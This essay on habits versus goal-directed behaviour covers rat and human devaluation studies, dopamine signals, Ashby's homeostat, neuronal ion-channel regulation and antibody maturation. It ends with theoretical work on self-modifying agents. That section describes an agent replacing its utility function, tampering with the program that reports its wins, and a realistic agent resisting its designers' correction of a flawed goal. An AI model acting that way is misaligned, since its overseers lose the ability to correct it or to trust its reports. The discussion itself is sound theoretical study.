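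## Habits and the brain systems that act without weighing outcomes

A rat may press a lever because it expects the press to bring food, or the lever may trigger the press much as acid on the skin triggers a frog's wipe. An observer can't tell which is happening while the rat still wants the food, so psychologists make the food unappealing and see whether the rat keeps pressing. Their results suggest that the same brain contains both mechanisms and that control can pass from one to the other.

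### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything, the first group pressed less than the controls. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

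The test withholds the food because, if each press produced a pellet the rat now disliked, the rat could learn from scratch that pressing was not worthwhile. Without pellets, it can respond to the change only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings this food, and that this food is now bad. Psychologists call the procedure outcome devaluation. They call behaviour goal-directed if it decreases when the outcome loses its value, and habitual if it doesn't.

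Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, connect the test to two older theories. Edward Thorndike thought reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, without the animal learning what the response is for. Edward Tolman thought the animal learns which outcome its action produces. If Tolman was right, a rat that presses a lever for food should press less when the food loses its value or when pressing stops producing food.

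Moderately trained rats behave as Tolman predicted. But Dickinson and his colleagues later found that rats with much more training kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Dickinson (1985) argued that rats form habits when they stop experiencing a relation between how much they press and how much they eat, not because of the amount of training itself. A beginner's rate of pressing varies, and it gets more food when it presses more. A well-trained rat presses steadily, so it no longer experiences this relation. Consistent with this, rats form habits after less training when the experimenter makes the amount of food depend only weakly on the rate of pressing.

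### A stored value and a computed one

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the difference with two methods of valuing an action. In their version of the task, pressing the lever drops a pellet into a tray, and the rat must then go to the tray to eat it. If the rat goes to the tray first, it gets nothing. Food has a value of 1 for a hungry rat.

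The first method computes values from a world model. The rat has learned that pressing leads to a pellet in the tray, and that going to the tray then leads to eating. It follows this chain forward and looks up the food's current value. Pressing is therefore worth 1, and going to the tray without pressing is worth 0.

The second method stores one number for each action in each situation, with no record of which outcome the number came from. A simple version updates the number after each action:

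new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

Here α determines how fast the rat learns. The result is the worth of any food the rat has just eaten or, if the action only led to a new situation, the highest stored value in that situation. Suppose α is 0.5 and every stored value starts at 0. On the first trial, the rat presses the lever and a pellet drops, but the stored values for this new situation are still 0, so the value of pressing stays at 0. The rat then goes to the tray and eats, which raises the value of going to the tray to 0.5. On the second trial, pressing leads to a situation worth 0.5, so the value of pressing rises to 0.25.

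| | Going to the full tray, stored | Pressing, stored | Pressing, computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 trial | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| After 2 trials | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| After 3 trials | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Food spoiled, before the next press | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the rat trusts a sequence of events it has seen once. When the food loses its value, the computed value of pressing drops to 0 immediately, because the calculation uses the food's current value. The stored value is still 1, because the rat has not pressed the lever since the food changed. Stored values would also fall during the test as the rat's presses went unrewarded. But they would fall equally fast whether or not the experimenter had devalued the food, so the test needs a control group.

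A rat that uses stored values may still compare its options. It can choose pressing over going to the empty tray because pressing has a stored value of 1 and going to the tray has a stored value of 0. This comparison is deliberation by Sourbut's definition, even though the rat doesn't predict what either action will bring. Failing the devaluation test shows that an animal's behaviour doesn't depend on the outcome's current value, but not that the animal considered only one action.

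Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain keeps both methods because each is more accurate in different circumstances. A world model makes better use of limited experience, but errors accumulate with each step of the calculation. Stored values take longer to learn, but retrieving them introduces little error. If the brain relies on whichever estimate is less uncertain, it should use the world model early in training and switch to stored values later.

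This also explains two exceptions to the effect of overtraining. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, perhaps because they have too little experience of each action for the stored values to be reliable. Going to the tray also tends to remain sensitive, although the evidence for this is weaker. This action is only one step from the food, so computing its value involves less error. Daw and colleagues built their model to explain known results and aimed to reproduce the general pattern rather than the exact numbers, so the fit supports the model only modestly.

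### Two systems in one brain

Lesion experiments give more direct evidence for two systems. In 2004, Yin and colleagues damaged the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the rat's brain. The rats learned to press the lever normally, but even after extensive training they pressed less when the food lost its value. Killcross and Coutureau had found the opposite in 2003. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, kept pressing for devalued food after only moderate training.

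Damage to one region prevents habits and damage to another makes them form early, which would be hard to explain if there were only one system. Each system can apparently control behaviour when the other is damaged. But the experiments don't establish that either region performs the calculations Daw and colleagues propose. Goal-directed behaviour also depends on several other areas, including the dorsomedial striatum and parts of the amygdala, so the world model, if there is one, isn't located in the prelimbic cortex alone.

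The striatum is the main input to a group of brain structures called the basal ganglia. *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) says researchers widely believe that these structures are involved in the learned selection of actions. In the textbook account, the output cells of the basal ganglia are active most of the time and inhibit the brain's movement centres, so they act as a brake on every action. One class of striatal cells, called D1 cells, releases the brake on a particular action, while another class, called D2 cells, applies it harder.

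For example, suppose the brake on each action has a strength of 10, and an action goes ahead when its brake falls below 3. A sound excites D1 cells that take 8 off the brake for turning left, which leaves 2. The sound also excites D1 cells that take 4 off the brake for turning right and D2 cells that add 3 to it, which leaves 9. The animal therefore turns left. The circuit has selected this action without representing what either turn would achieve. Learning can change the selection by changing how strongly the sound excites each group of cells.

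### A teaching signal that ignores success

Dopamine, a chemical messenger, helps change those connections. Its best-known teaching signal is the reward prediction error, the bracketed difference in the formula for stored values. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains that the signal works in both directions. If a rat expects a reward of 0.75 and gets 1, the error is +0.25 and the stored value rises. If the rat gets nothing, the error is −0.75 and the value falls.

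*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a second signal, the action prediction error, which doesn't depend on reward. It is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. Such a signal would make the animal more likely to repeat the action in the same situation.

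The researchers trained mice to go to a port on the left or the right, depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. As the mice did this, the researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear end. Dopamine there rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to reward. The response to movement shrank as the mice learned the task and their actions became more predictable. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Making the reward unexpectedly large or small had no significant effect.

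Greenstreet and colleagues tested whether the signal drives learning by using light to trigger dopamine release as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose the side paired with stimulation. The stimulation didn't affect the choice on the trial when it occurred, so it seems to have changed later behaviour instead of directly triggering movement. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no such effect, and mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received stimulation.

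A simplified rule for the strength of the link between a high tone and going left might be

new strength = old strength + α × (action − old strength),

where the action is 1 if the mouse goes left and 0 if it goes right. Suppose that α is 0.1 and the strength is 0.5, which is also the probability of going left. The strength rises to 0.55 if the mouse goes left and falls to 0.45 if it goes right. Since each is equally likely, the average stays at 0.5. The rule may eventually settle on one side by chance, but that side is as likely to be the wrong one as the right one.

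If a different system, which does learn from reward, chooses left on 80% of high tones, the strength of the link moves towards 0.8 and averages about 0.76 after 20 trials. The link then reproduces a successful response, even though the rule that updates it does not include reward.

Greenstreet and colleagues found the same division of labour in their own, more detailed model. A system that learned from reward could learn the task alone, but it learned faster when combined with a system that learned only from action prediction errors, which couldn't learn the task by itself. Their results in mice were consistent with this. Silencing cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect on choices early in training, but the effect began to grow once mice chose correctly on more than about 65% of trials.

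A habit forms much as a path forms across a lawn, where each walker flattens the grass and makes the next more likely to go the same way. Each time a person repeats an action, they become more likely to repeat it again, whether or not it is useful. Habits are usually useful, but only because people mostly had a goal in mind when they first repeated the action.

The tail of the striatum may therefore be an unintelligent subsystem that changes an animal's later behaviour without measuring success. Its connections change through the brain's own activity. Greenstreet and colleagues cite evidence that links of this kind last more than 100 days without reward in the corresponding region of the primate brain. This stability saves the animal from relearning what usually works, but it also preserves a response after circumstances have changed.

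There are two reasons for caution. First, Greenstreet and colleagues excluded eight mice whose recordings showed responses to reward, because they judged that the recording fibres had missed the region. They imaged six of the brains to check. These exclusions could make the signal look more independent of reward than it is, though the stimulation experiments don't rely on them. Second, other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw this in their own mice. They suggest that separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals.

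Dopamine signals elsewhere in the striatum also track more than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found responses to errors in predicting neutral cues while rats learned that one cue followed another. That kind of learning could help build a world model. A teaching signal without value can therefore serve different purposes, and it matters whether the signal teaches an animal what will happen or only what to do.

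### Five failures to produce a habit in people

If repetition produces habits, longer training should make people insensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported this effect in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce it, including two replications of the 2009 study.

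| Task | People | Training compared | Effect of longer training on habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | None found; evidence inconclusive |
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | None found; evidence inconclusive |
| Pressing keys for imaginary coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Moderate evidence of no effect |
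| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Moderate evidence of no effect |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Moderate evidence of no effect |

In the first experiment, the researchers devalued one shock by disconnecting the electrodes on that wrist. People largely stopped pressing the pedal that had prevented that shock but kept pressing the other. In the Amsterdam experiment, people made over 11,000 key presses on average in the longer training and about 2,100 in the shorter training. After eating their fill of one snack, both groups cut back similarly on pressing for it.

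These failures don't show that people lack habits. De Wit and colleagues note that the training may have been too short, and cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a habit. In all five experiments, people still made some responses for devalued outcomes, but longer training didn't reliably increase them. Healthy people may also form the link between signal and response but override it when they pay attention. The 2009 study took place inside a noisy brain scanner, which may have made the link harder to override.

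The devaluation test has a weakness because it measures the behavior of the whole animal or person, not the habit system alone. Someone who keeps pressing after the outcome loses its value may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and someone who stops may still have the habit if goal-directed control is overriding it.

Later experiments have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a phone game that made people less sensitive to devaluation as they trained. But people who engaged more with the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they got more training and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responses after one session of about an hour. In the first version of the task, about half of the participants had to be excluded, and nobody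 has yet checked whether the task predicts people's habits in daily life.

The phone study is also a problem for the idea that habits are stored values. In an exploratory analysis, people who relied more on learning from stored values were more goal-directed, not more habitual. De Wit and colleagues had already noted two studies in which such learning was unrelated to performance after devaluation. Stored values may not be what makes human behaviour habitual, or the task researchers use to measure this learning may measure something else. The idea that habits strengthen by repetition alone would avoid this problem, because it doesn't require stored values.

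Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, propose instead that the goal-directed system chooses a whole sequence of actions, which the animal then carries out without evaluating each step. A commuter, for instance, may decide to drive to work and then make every familiar turn without considering the alternatives. On this account, habits carry out goal-directed choices rather than compete with them. An action can therefore be unresponsive to its outcome because the animal is partway through a sequence, even if it deliberated before starting.

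People can also use deliberation to set up a reaction in advance. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* discusses plans of the form "if I see X, I will do Y". Such plans have disrupted a response that people had practised for five days in a laboratory, but they did not break smoking habits.

### Choices that matter and choices that don't

The readiness potential is a slow change in electrical activity, measured at the top of the scalp, that precedes a voluntary movement. In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet and colleagues found that it began before people reported having decided to move. Some researchers concluded that the brain decides unconsciously and that the feeling of choosing comes too late to matter, but Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment instead of another.

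Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared choices that didn't affect the outcome with choices that did. They showed 18 people pairs of charities and asked them to press a left or right key. In some blocks, the choice determined which charity would receive $1,000. In others, both charities would receive $500 whichever key the person pressed.

When the choice mattered, people took 2.3 seconds on average, and their choices agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time. When it didn't matter, they took 1.0 second on average and the agreement fell to 52%, which is close to chance. Choosing at random was reasonable then, since both keys led to the same donations.

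The researchers found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary choices but no significant one before the consequential choices. They found no sign that the longer response times explained this difference. Another signal, which reflects preparation to move a particular hand, was equally strong in both conditions, so the difference seems to lie in how people reached the choice rather than in how they carried it out.

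Maoz and colleagues explain the result with a model from Schurger and colleagues, in which activity in a movement area drifts up and down at random and a person moves when it reaches a certain level. When many recordings are lined up by the moment of movement and averaged, the average rises towards that level because every recording had to reach it. The start of the rise doesn't mark a decision, since the activity could still have drifted down again. In consequential choices, the values of the options would determine the outcome instead, so random activity in the movement area wouldn't produce the same pattern.

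This is evidence against generalising from arbitrary movements to all human decisions, but it doesn't show that random activity causes arbitrary movements. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) argues that the evidence for that causal claim is still only indirect, and *Probing for intentions* (2025) describes the meaning of the readiness potential as contested. The absence of a readiness potential is also less certain than its presence, because the statistics either favoured a true absence or were inconclusive, depending partly on which stretch of the recording the researchers used as a baseline.

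The experiment also doesn't show that people foresaw the consequences when the choice mattered. They had already rated the charities, so they could have chosen by comparing the two ratings from memory, without considering what either charity would do with the money. They took longer when the two ratings were close, which suggests that the ratings affected the choice, but the extra time need not mean that they considered the consequences. Maoz and colleagues model the choice as a race between two signals that build up towards a threshold, and such a race also tends to take longer when the signals are similar in strength.

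## Systems that reorganise themselves without foresight

A habit can strengthen whether or not the repeated action succeeds. The homeostat, a machine built by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby in 1948, instead kept its internal connections while they worked and changed them at random when they failed. Ashby (1952) used it in *Design for a Brain* to argue that a purely mechanical system can learn to behave adaptively.

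### Four magnets and four switches

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sends the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet has turned from the centre, and the currents it receives turn its own magnet. Moving one magnet moves the others, which then affect the first. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the magnets either return to the centre after a push or swing away from it faster and faster.

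Ashby used the term "essential variables" for quantities, such as body temperature, that an animal must keep within limits to survive. In the homeostat, the angles of the magnets play this role, and the limit is about 45 degrees. A magnet that turns that far closes a relay, which drives a stepping switch in the same unit. Each of the switch's 25 positions gives the unit's incoming connections different strengths and directions, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back within the limit. Together, the four switches allow 25⁴, or 390,625, different wirings.

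Suppose one unit feeds back into itself, and its present setting increases the magnet's deviation by half every second. A push of 10 degrees grows to 15, 23, 34 and then 51 degrees, which passes the limit, so the switch steps to a new setting. If that setting also increases the deviation, the magnet stays past the limit and the switch steps again. If it instead halves the deviation every second, the magnet returns to 25 degrees, then 13, and the switch stays where it is. In one recorded test of a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand to make the unit unstable, and the first new setting restored stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked.

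An ordinary control system can't recover from being wired the wrong way round. If a mechanic reverses the connections between an aeroplane's automatic pilot and its wing flaps, the system will keep making every roll worse. A homeostat would make the roll worse only until the deviation passed a set limit, and would then try other connections. The homeostat can also cope with changes its designer never considered. Ashby joined two of its magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, and the machine found a wiring that was stable with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, that wiring was unstable.

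Repeated disturbance makes the homeostat less responsive. Ashby repeatedly pushed one magnet through the same angle, which affected a second unit through that unit's switch. Whenever the second magnet swung past its limit, its switch stepped and changed the wiring that had produced the swing. After the fourth change, the push produced only a small movement, so the switch stayed put and the wiring remained. Ashby compares this with habituation in animals, such as a snail that stops withdrawing into its shell when someone taps its support lightly and often.

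### How long a blind search takes

In the tests that Ashby recorded with one or two units, the machine needed between one and four steps to become stable. He then calculated how long the search would take in a larger system. Let N be the number of parts and p the probability that a given part becomes stable in any one second. He considered three arrangements:

- If all the parts must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/pᴺ seconds.
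- If the parts become stable in sequence, and each stays stable while the next one searches, the wait is N/p seconds.
- If the parts search independently and each keeps its own success, the wait is of the order of 1/p seconds.

The table shows the waits when p is one half. The last column gives the time until the slowest part has settled, which is somewhat longer than Ashby's rough estimate.

| Parts | All at once | In sequence | Independently |
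|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 seconds | 8 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 10 | 17 minutes | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 12 days | 40 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries | 33 minutes | 11 seconds |

Independent search is fast because about half of the remaining parts settle every second, leaving only about one of a thousand unsettled after ten seconds. For a thousand parts in sequence, Ashby prints 8 minutes, but his formula gives 33. He apparently multiplied by p instead of dividing by it, though the error doesn't affect his argument.

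The homeostat's units must all become stable at the same time. Every magnet affects every other, so a new setting that steadies one can upset the rest. This hardly matters with four units, but Ashby concluded that a homeostat with as many parts as a brain would never become stable in practice.

The same difficulty arises when one wiring has to suit several environments. Suppose a wiring has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the homeostat takes one second on average to find a wiring that suits a single environment. Finding one that suits three would take 100 seconds, and finding one that suits twenty would take about 3 billion centuries. The homeostat also cannot learn the environments one by one, because it usually loses its adaptation to the first when it adapts to the second.

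Dividing the system into separate parts solves the problem of time, but parts that don't interact can't coordinate. Ashby describes an experiment in which a sea anemone received pieces of meat alternating with filter paper soaked in meat juice, all on one side of its mouth. After eight or ten trials, that side accepted only the meat. The other side still accepted both and had to learn the difference for itself. Separate learning protects what each part has learned, but some actions require coordination. Whether a movement of the tongue is right, for example, depends on what the teeth are doing. Ashby spends the rest of his book on his own proposal, a system whose parts are connected only some of the time.

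Blind reorganisation is therefore practical only when the system can detect and keep partial successes, and can survive its failures. Suppose that one position of the magnets released a powerful spring that dragged them away from the centre. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position, because it reacts only when a limit is reached, and by then the spring would have acted. A rational agent with a world model could reject the position, or a bad wiring, without trying it. Ashby counts this failure in his machine's favour as a model of the brain, since animals also walk into traps and eat tasteless poison. That is fair for animals facing a new danger, but it doesn't explain how a person avoids a cliff after reading a sign.

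### Neurons that adjust towards a target

A system can avoid a random search if its error shows which way to change. Neurons seem to regulate their ion channels this way. Ion channels are proteins in the cell membrane that let charged particles through, and the mix of channel types largely determines how a neuron fires. The neuron constantly replaces these proteins, yet it can keep a similar firing pattern.

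O’Leary, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Cell Types, Network Homeostasis, and Pathological Compensation*, derived a simple model of how this could work. Calcium enters a neuron when it fires, so the average calcium level indicates how active the neuron has been. For each type of channel i, the model has two equations:

τᵢ dmᵢ/dt = Ca_target − Ca

τ_g dgᵢ/dt = mᵢ − gᵢ

Here mᵢ is the amount of messenger RNA for the channel, the template from which the cell builds it, and gᵢ is the channel's conductance, or how readily current passes through all the channels of that type. The constants τᵢ and τ_g determine how slowly each quantity changes. The cell makes more channels of every regulated type when calcium is below its target and fewer when calcium is above it. As with methylation in *E. coli*, the adjustment is a running total of past errors, so it stops only when the average error is zero.

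The cell doesn't need to store its calcium target, because the target follows from how fast the cell makes and breaks down a regulatory enzyme. In the model, the cell makes the enzyme at a rate that depends on calcium and breaks it down at a constant rate. If it makes 2 units of enzyme per hour for each unit of calcium and breaks down 10 units per hour, the amount of enzyme is steady only when calcium is at the target level of 5.

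The τᵢ constants determine the mix of channels. In a neuron that starts with few channels, a channel type with half the τᵢ of another ends up with twice the conductance. When O'Leary and colleagues simulated 20 neurons from random starting points, the final conductances varied several-fold between neurons, but all of them fired in similar bursts. Other constants produced cells that fired steadily or responded differently to an input.

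One regulator has to control all the channels, at least in this model. If two channel types had separate regulators with slightly different calcium targets, no calcium level would match both. The errors would accumulate without limit, and in the simulation both conductances kept growing.

### When regulation does the damage

The same rule can harm a neuron that has lost some of its channels, because the rule responds to calcium and not to whether the neuron works. *Homeostasis, failure of homeostasis and degenerate ion channel regulation* (O'Leary, 2018) explains this with a thought experiment about two channel types. In the following version, which uses invented numbers, calcium equals the sum of the two conductances and its target is 10. Regulation changes both conductances by equal amounts, and the neuron works only if conductance A is between 3 and 6.

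| | A | B | Calcium | Does the neuron work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy neuron | 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Half of A lost | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | No |
| The same neuron after regulation | 3.75 | 6.25 | 10 | Yes |
| Half of B lost | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| The same neuron after regulation | 6.25 | 3.75 | 10 | No |

Regulation repairs the neuron that lost half of A, but it disables the one that lost half of B, which was working until the regulation began. If B disappears completely, regulation can change only A, which it raises to 10.

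In O'Leary's detailed simulations of pacemaker neurons, deleting one channel stopped a neuron's normal bursts, and regulation almost fully restored them. A different neuron kept firing steadily after it lost a particular calcium channel, but regulation later destroyed its function. The same regulatory rule produced both results without special tuning.

Showing that this happens in real nervous systems is harder. In animal models of Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy, neurons that lack one type of sodium channel make more of another, but this doesn't make up for the loss. O'Leary treats such cases only as consistent with the theory, since the remaining channels may be unable to compensate for some losses. In the model, a common pathway regulates the channels, but real regulation may be more elaborate.

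Regulation can do harm, but it is still useful in normal life. Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary (2020), in *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion*, showed that regulation by calcium can compensate for the effects of growth on a neuron's firing. Crustacean neurons keep similar firing patterns although they become several times larger between youth and adulthood. Growth happens in every generation, while the deletion of one particular channel is much rarer, so natural selection has had many more chances to favour a rule that copes with growth.

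### Antibodies that improve by mutation

The immune system searches at random, like the homeostat, but tests many variants at once. A B cell is a white blood cell that carries one kind of antibody on its surface, and its descendants can release that antibody into the blood. During an infection, B cells whose antibodies bind to part of the invader, called the antigen, gather in lymph nodes and the spleen, where they form clusters known as germinal centres. There they go through repeated rounds of mutation and selection:

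1. The B cells divide, and an enzyme called AID damages the DNA of their antibody genes. Faulty repair leaves mutations at a rate of roughly one per thousand bases per division, around a million times the ordinary rate. The stretches of DNA that encode the binding site are about 700 bases long in total, so a cell acquires a little under one mutation there per division.
2. The B cells then collect antigen from the surface of other cells. A B cell with a better binding site tends to collect more.
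3. B cells display fragments of what they have collected to helper T cells. Those that display more receive stronger signals to survive and divide, while most of the others die.

Over several weeks, the antibodies typically come to bind ten to a hundred times more tightly, and sometimes more. Immunologists measure binding by the dissociation constant K, the concentration of antigen at which half of the binding sites are occupied. At a concentration C, the occupied fraction is C/(C + K). If K falls from 100 nanomolar to 1 nanomolar, the occupied fraction at 1 nanomolar of antigen rises from about 1% to 50%.

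The rounds matter for the reason Ashby gave in his argument about search time. Suppose a large improvement requires three particular changes to the DNA. Each has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 per division, since a mutated base can change into any of three others. All three would occur together in about one in 27 billion divisions. But a germinal centre contains thousands of B cells, so any one of the changes is likely to occur within a few rounds. If it improves binding, the cells that carry it multiply, and the next change can occur in any of their descendants. This works only if each change helps on its own. If two changes improve binding together but each weakens it alone, cells with only one will probably die before the second occurs.

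### What triggers a change and what keeps it

All three systems reorganise themselves without predicting the result, but they differ in where the changes come from and how the system tests them.

| | Homeostat | Neuron | B cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a change | A magnet passes its limit | Calcium differs from its target | An antigen binds, and T cells respond |
| What proposes the change | A switch with random settings | A rule that raises or lowers all regulated channels together | Random mutation |
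| What keeps the change | The magnet returns within its limit | Calcium returns to its target | Cells that bind better divide more |
| What the test can miss | Harm that doesn't move a magnet | Whether the neuron fires usefully | Whether binding stops the infection |

By Sourbut's definitions, the neuron's adjustment is a reaction, because the rule produces only one change at a time. The competition between B cells counts as deliberation, and so does natural selection. The homeostat is closer to a reaction, since it tries one wiring at a time and never compares two.

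The last row of the table matters most for judging how well such systems work. Each system tests its changes against a signal that usually accompanies success and stops when the signal is right, so it can stop without having succeeded. Ashby saw the same weakness in people, and describes a seven-year-old girl who had never felt pain. As a small child she crawled over rocks until the skin came off her hands and knees, and her mother several times found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. She may have been able to learn, but without pain nothing triggered a change in her behaviour.

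### Acting on oneself and being changed

In one test with two units, Ashby reversed by hand the connection from the first unit to the second. The magnets swung past their limits, and the first unit's switch stepped to a setting that reversed the connection from the second unit back to the first, which made the machine stable again. This second reversal was the same kind of physical change as Ashby's, but the machine made it itself. The machine's state triggered the step, its switch carried it out, and the result determined whether the new setting lasted.

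A mere trace of past events doesn't meet these conditions. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (Šekrst, 2026) gives the example of a bent branch, which retains the effect of past forces but doesn't use it to regulate the tree's future. Wear on a thermostat's contacts is similar.

Ashby argues that whether a machine with fixed laws can change its own rule depends on which variables one describes. The homeostat's four magnets and four switches together follow one rule that never changes. Someone who could see only the magnets would find that they followed one rule for a while and then, for no visible reason, another. Critch's formal definition of a living system leaves open which part of the interior to treat as its organisation. In the homeostat the choice is easy, because the switches step only after a failure and otherwise stay still while the magnets move.

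Šekrst argues that Ashby's essential variables are norms internal to the system, since a system reorganises when it passes its own limits and not because of an external goal. This is more convincing for a neuron than for the homeostat. The neuron's enzymes set its calcium target, and its firing helps keep the animal alive. But Ashby chose the homeostat's 45-degree limit, and the machine comes to no harm if its magnets stay beyond it.

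The immune system gets better at binding an antigen by replacing its cells, but an individual B cell doesn't come to bind better in the way that a homeostat becomes stable. The B cell does change itself, because its own enzyme mutates its antibody genes. Its survival then depends on antigen and survival signals supplied by other cells, and most of the mutants die.

Some biologists and philosophers go further and claim that organisms actively and purposively control their own development. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, argues that the evidence from developmental and evolutionary biology doesn't support a literal reading of this claim. Most of his thesis defends the view that organisms can control their behaviour and make real choices, but he objects to extending that kind of agency to how they grow.

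Šekrst argues from self-regulation that fungi have minimal cognition, a more modest ability than agency. Part of her evidence is that a fungal network can regrow towards food it has previously encountered, even after being moved. Her criteria require feedback, the maintenance of internal conditions, and changes that carry past experience into future behaviour, but they don't require the fungus to represent a goal. Potter defines agency as choosing and controlling actions on the basis of one's own purposes, goals or reasons, so a fungus could meet her standard for minimal cognition without meeting his for agency.

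The ion-channel model gives a reason to keep these standards apart. Its simulated neurons keep adjusting their channels until calcium reaches its target, even when this destroys a function that the original damage had left intact. If a neuron controlled its channels in order to fire properly, and could detect how well it was firing, it would stop adjusting them when its firing got worse.

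## Self-modification by proof and self-modification by trial

The simulated neurons adjust their channels without predicting what the adjustment will do. A rational agent would treat a change to itself as one more option. It would predict how it would behave after the change and compare the results with those of staying the same. Its choice can depend on whether it judges the results by its present utility function or the one it would have after the change.

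### Judging a change by the present goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions still pursue them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this argument holds.

In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with the policy it will follow from the next step on. A policy is a function from the whole history of actions and perceptions to the next action. Critch's rule also returns a new interior with each action, but here the agent chooses its next policy by expected utility. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model, because a single policy can prescribe different behaviour after different experiences.

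Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum, 1. Suppose each game is one step, a win is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0. The agent wins 60% of games while it tries to win and 5% once it has no reason to. It multiplies utility by a discount factor γ = 0.9 for each step of delay, so an average of r per game is worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r, in total.

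| Kind of agent | Utility function it uses | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent switches its goal, because after the switch it will rate every position as perfect. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to go on playing as before whatever it does to itself, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would start losing, which is bad by its present standard, so it keeps its goal.

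Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original utility function. A new policy that would choose badly after some possible perception is less valuable to adopt, so an optimal agent never adopts it. The same reasoning applies to each later policy. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

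The theorem assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility function depend on the modifications themselves. It also covers only situations that the agent's own actions lead to, so a later policy could be terrible in a situation that never arises. And it covers changes to the agent but not to its inputs, so the chess player might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

Preserving a goal is good only if the goal itself is good. A realistic agent with a badly specified utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If they had built it to learn its goal gradually, or to explore even when exploring lowered its expected utility, it might remove those features too.

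### A machine that waits for a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with a solver, which deals with the environment and may be mediocre, and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms describing the computer, the program's own initial code, the possible environments and the utility function. It generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs of a statement of this form:

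utility of running the rewrite at time t > utility of not running it

When the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the searcher. The rewrite may even replace the utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one, so the chess player's switch would fail this test.

A machine that doesn't run the rewrite continues to search and may find a better one later. The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of that possibility, so the proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. The comparison is only with what the existing searcher would have found, so the new program may not be the best conceivable one, and the result holds only if the axioms are consistent.

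Some of these proofs would be short. If pressing a lever forever earns the most reward, the machine could easily prove that it should stop a long set-up procedure and start pressing. The machine also does not have to calculate exact utilities. For example, it may be able to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the new code.

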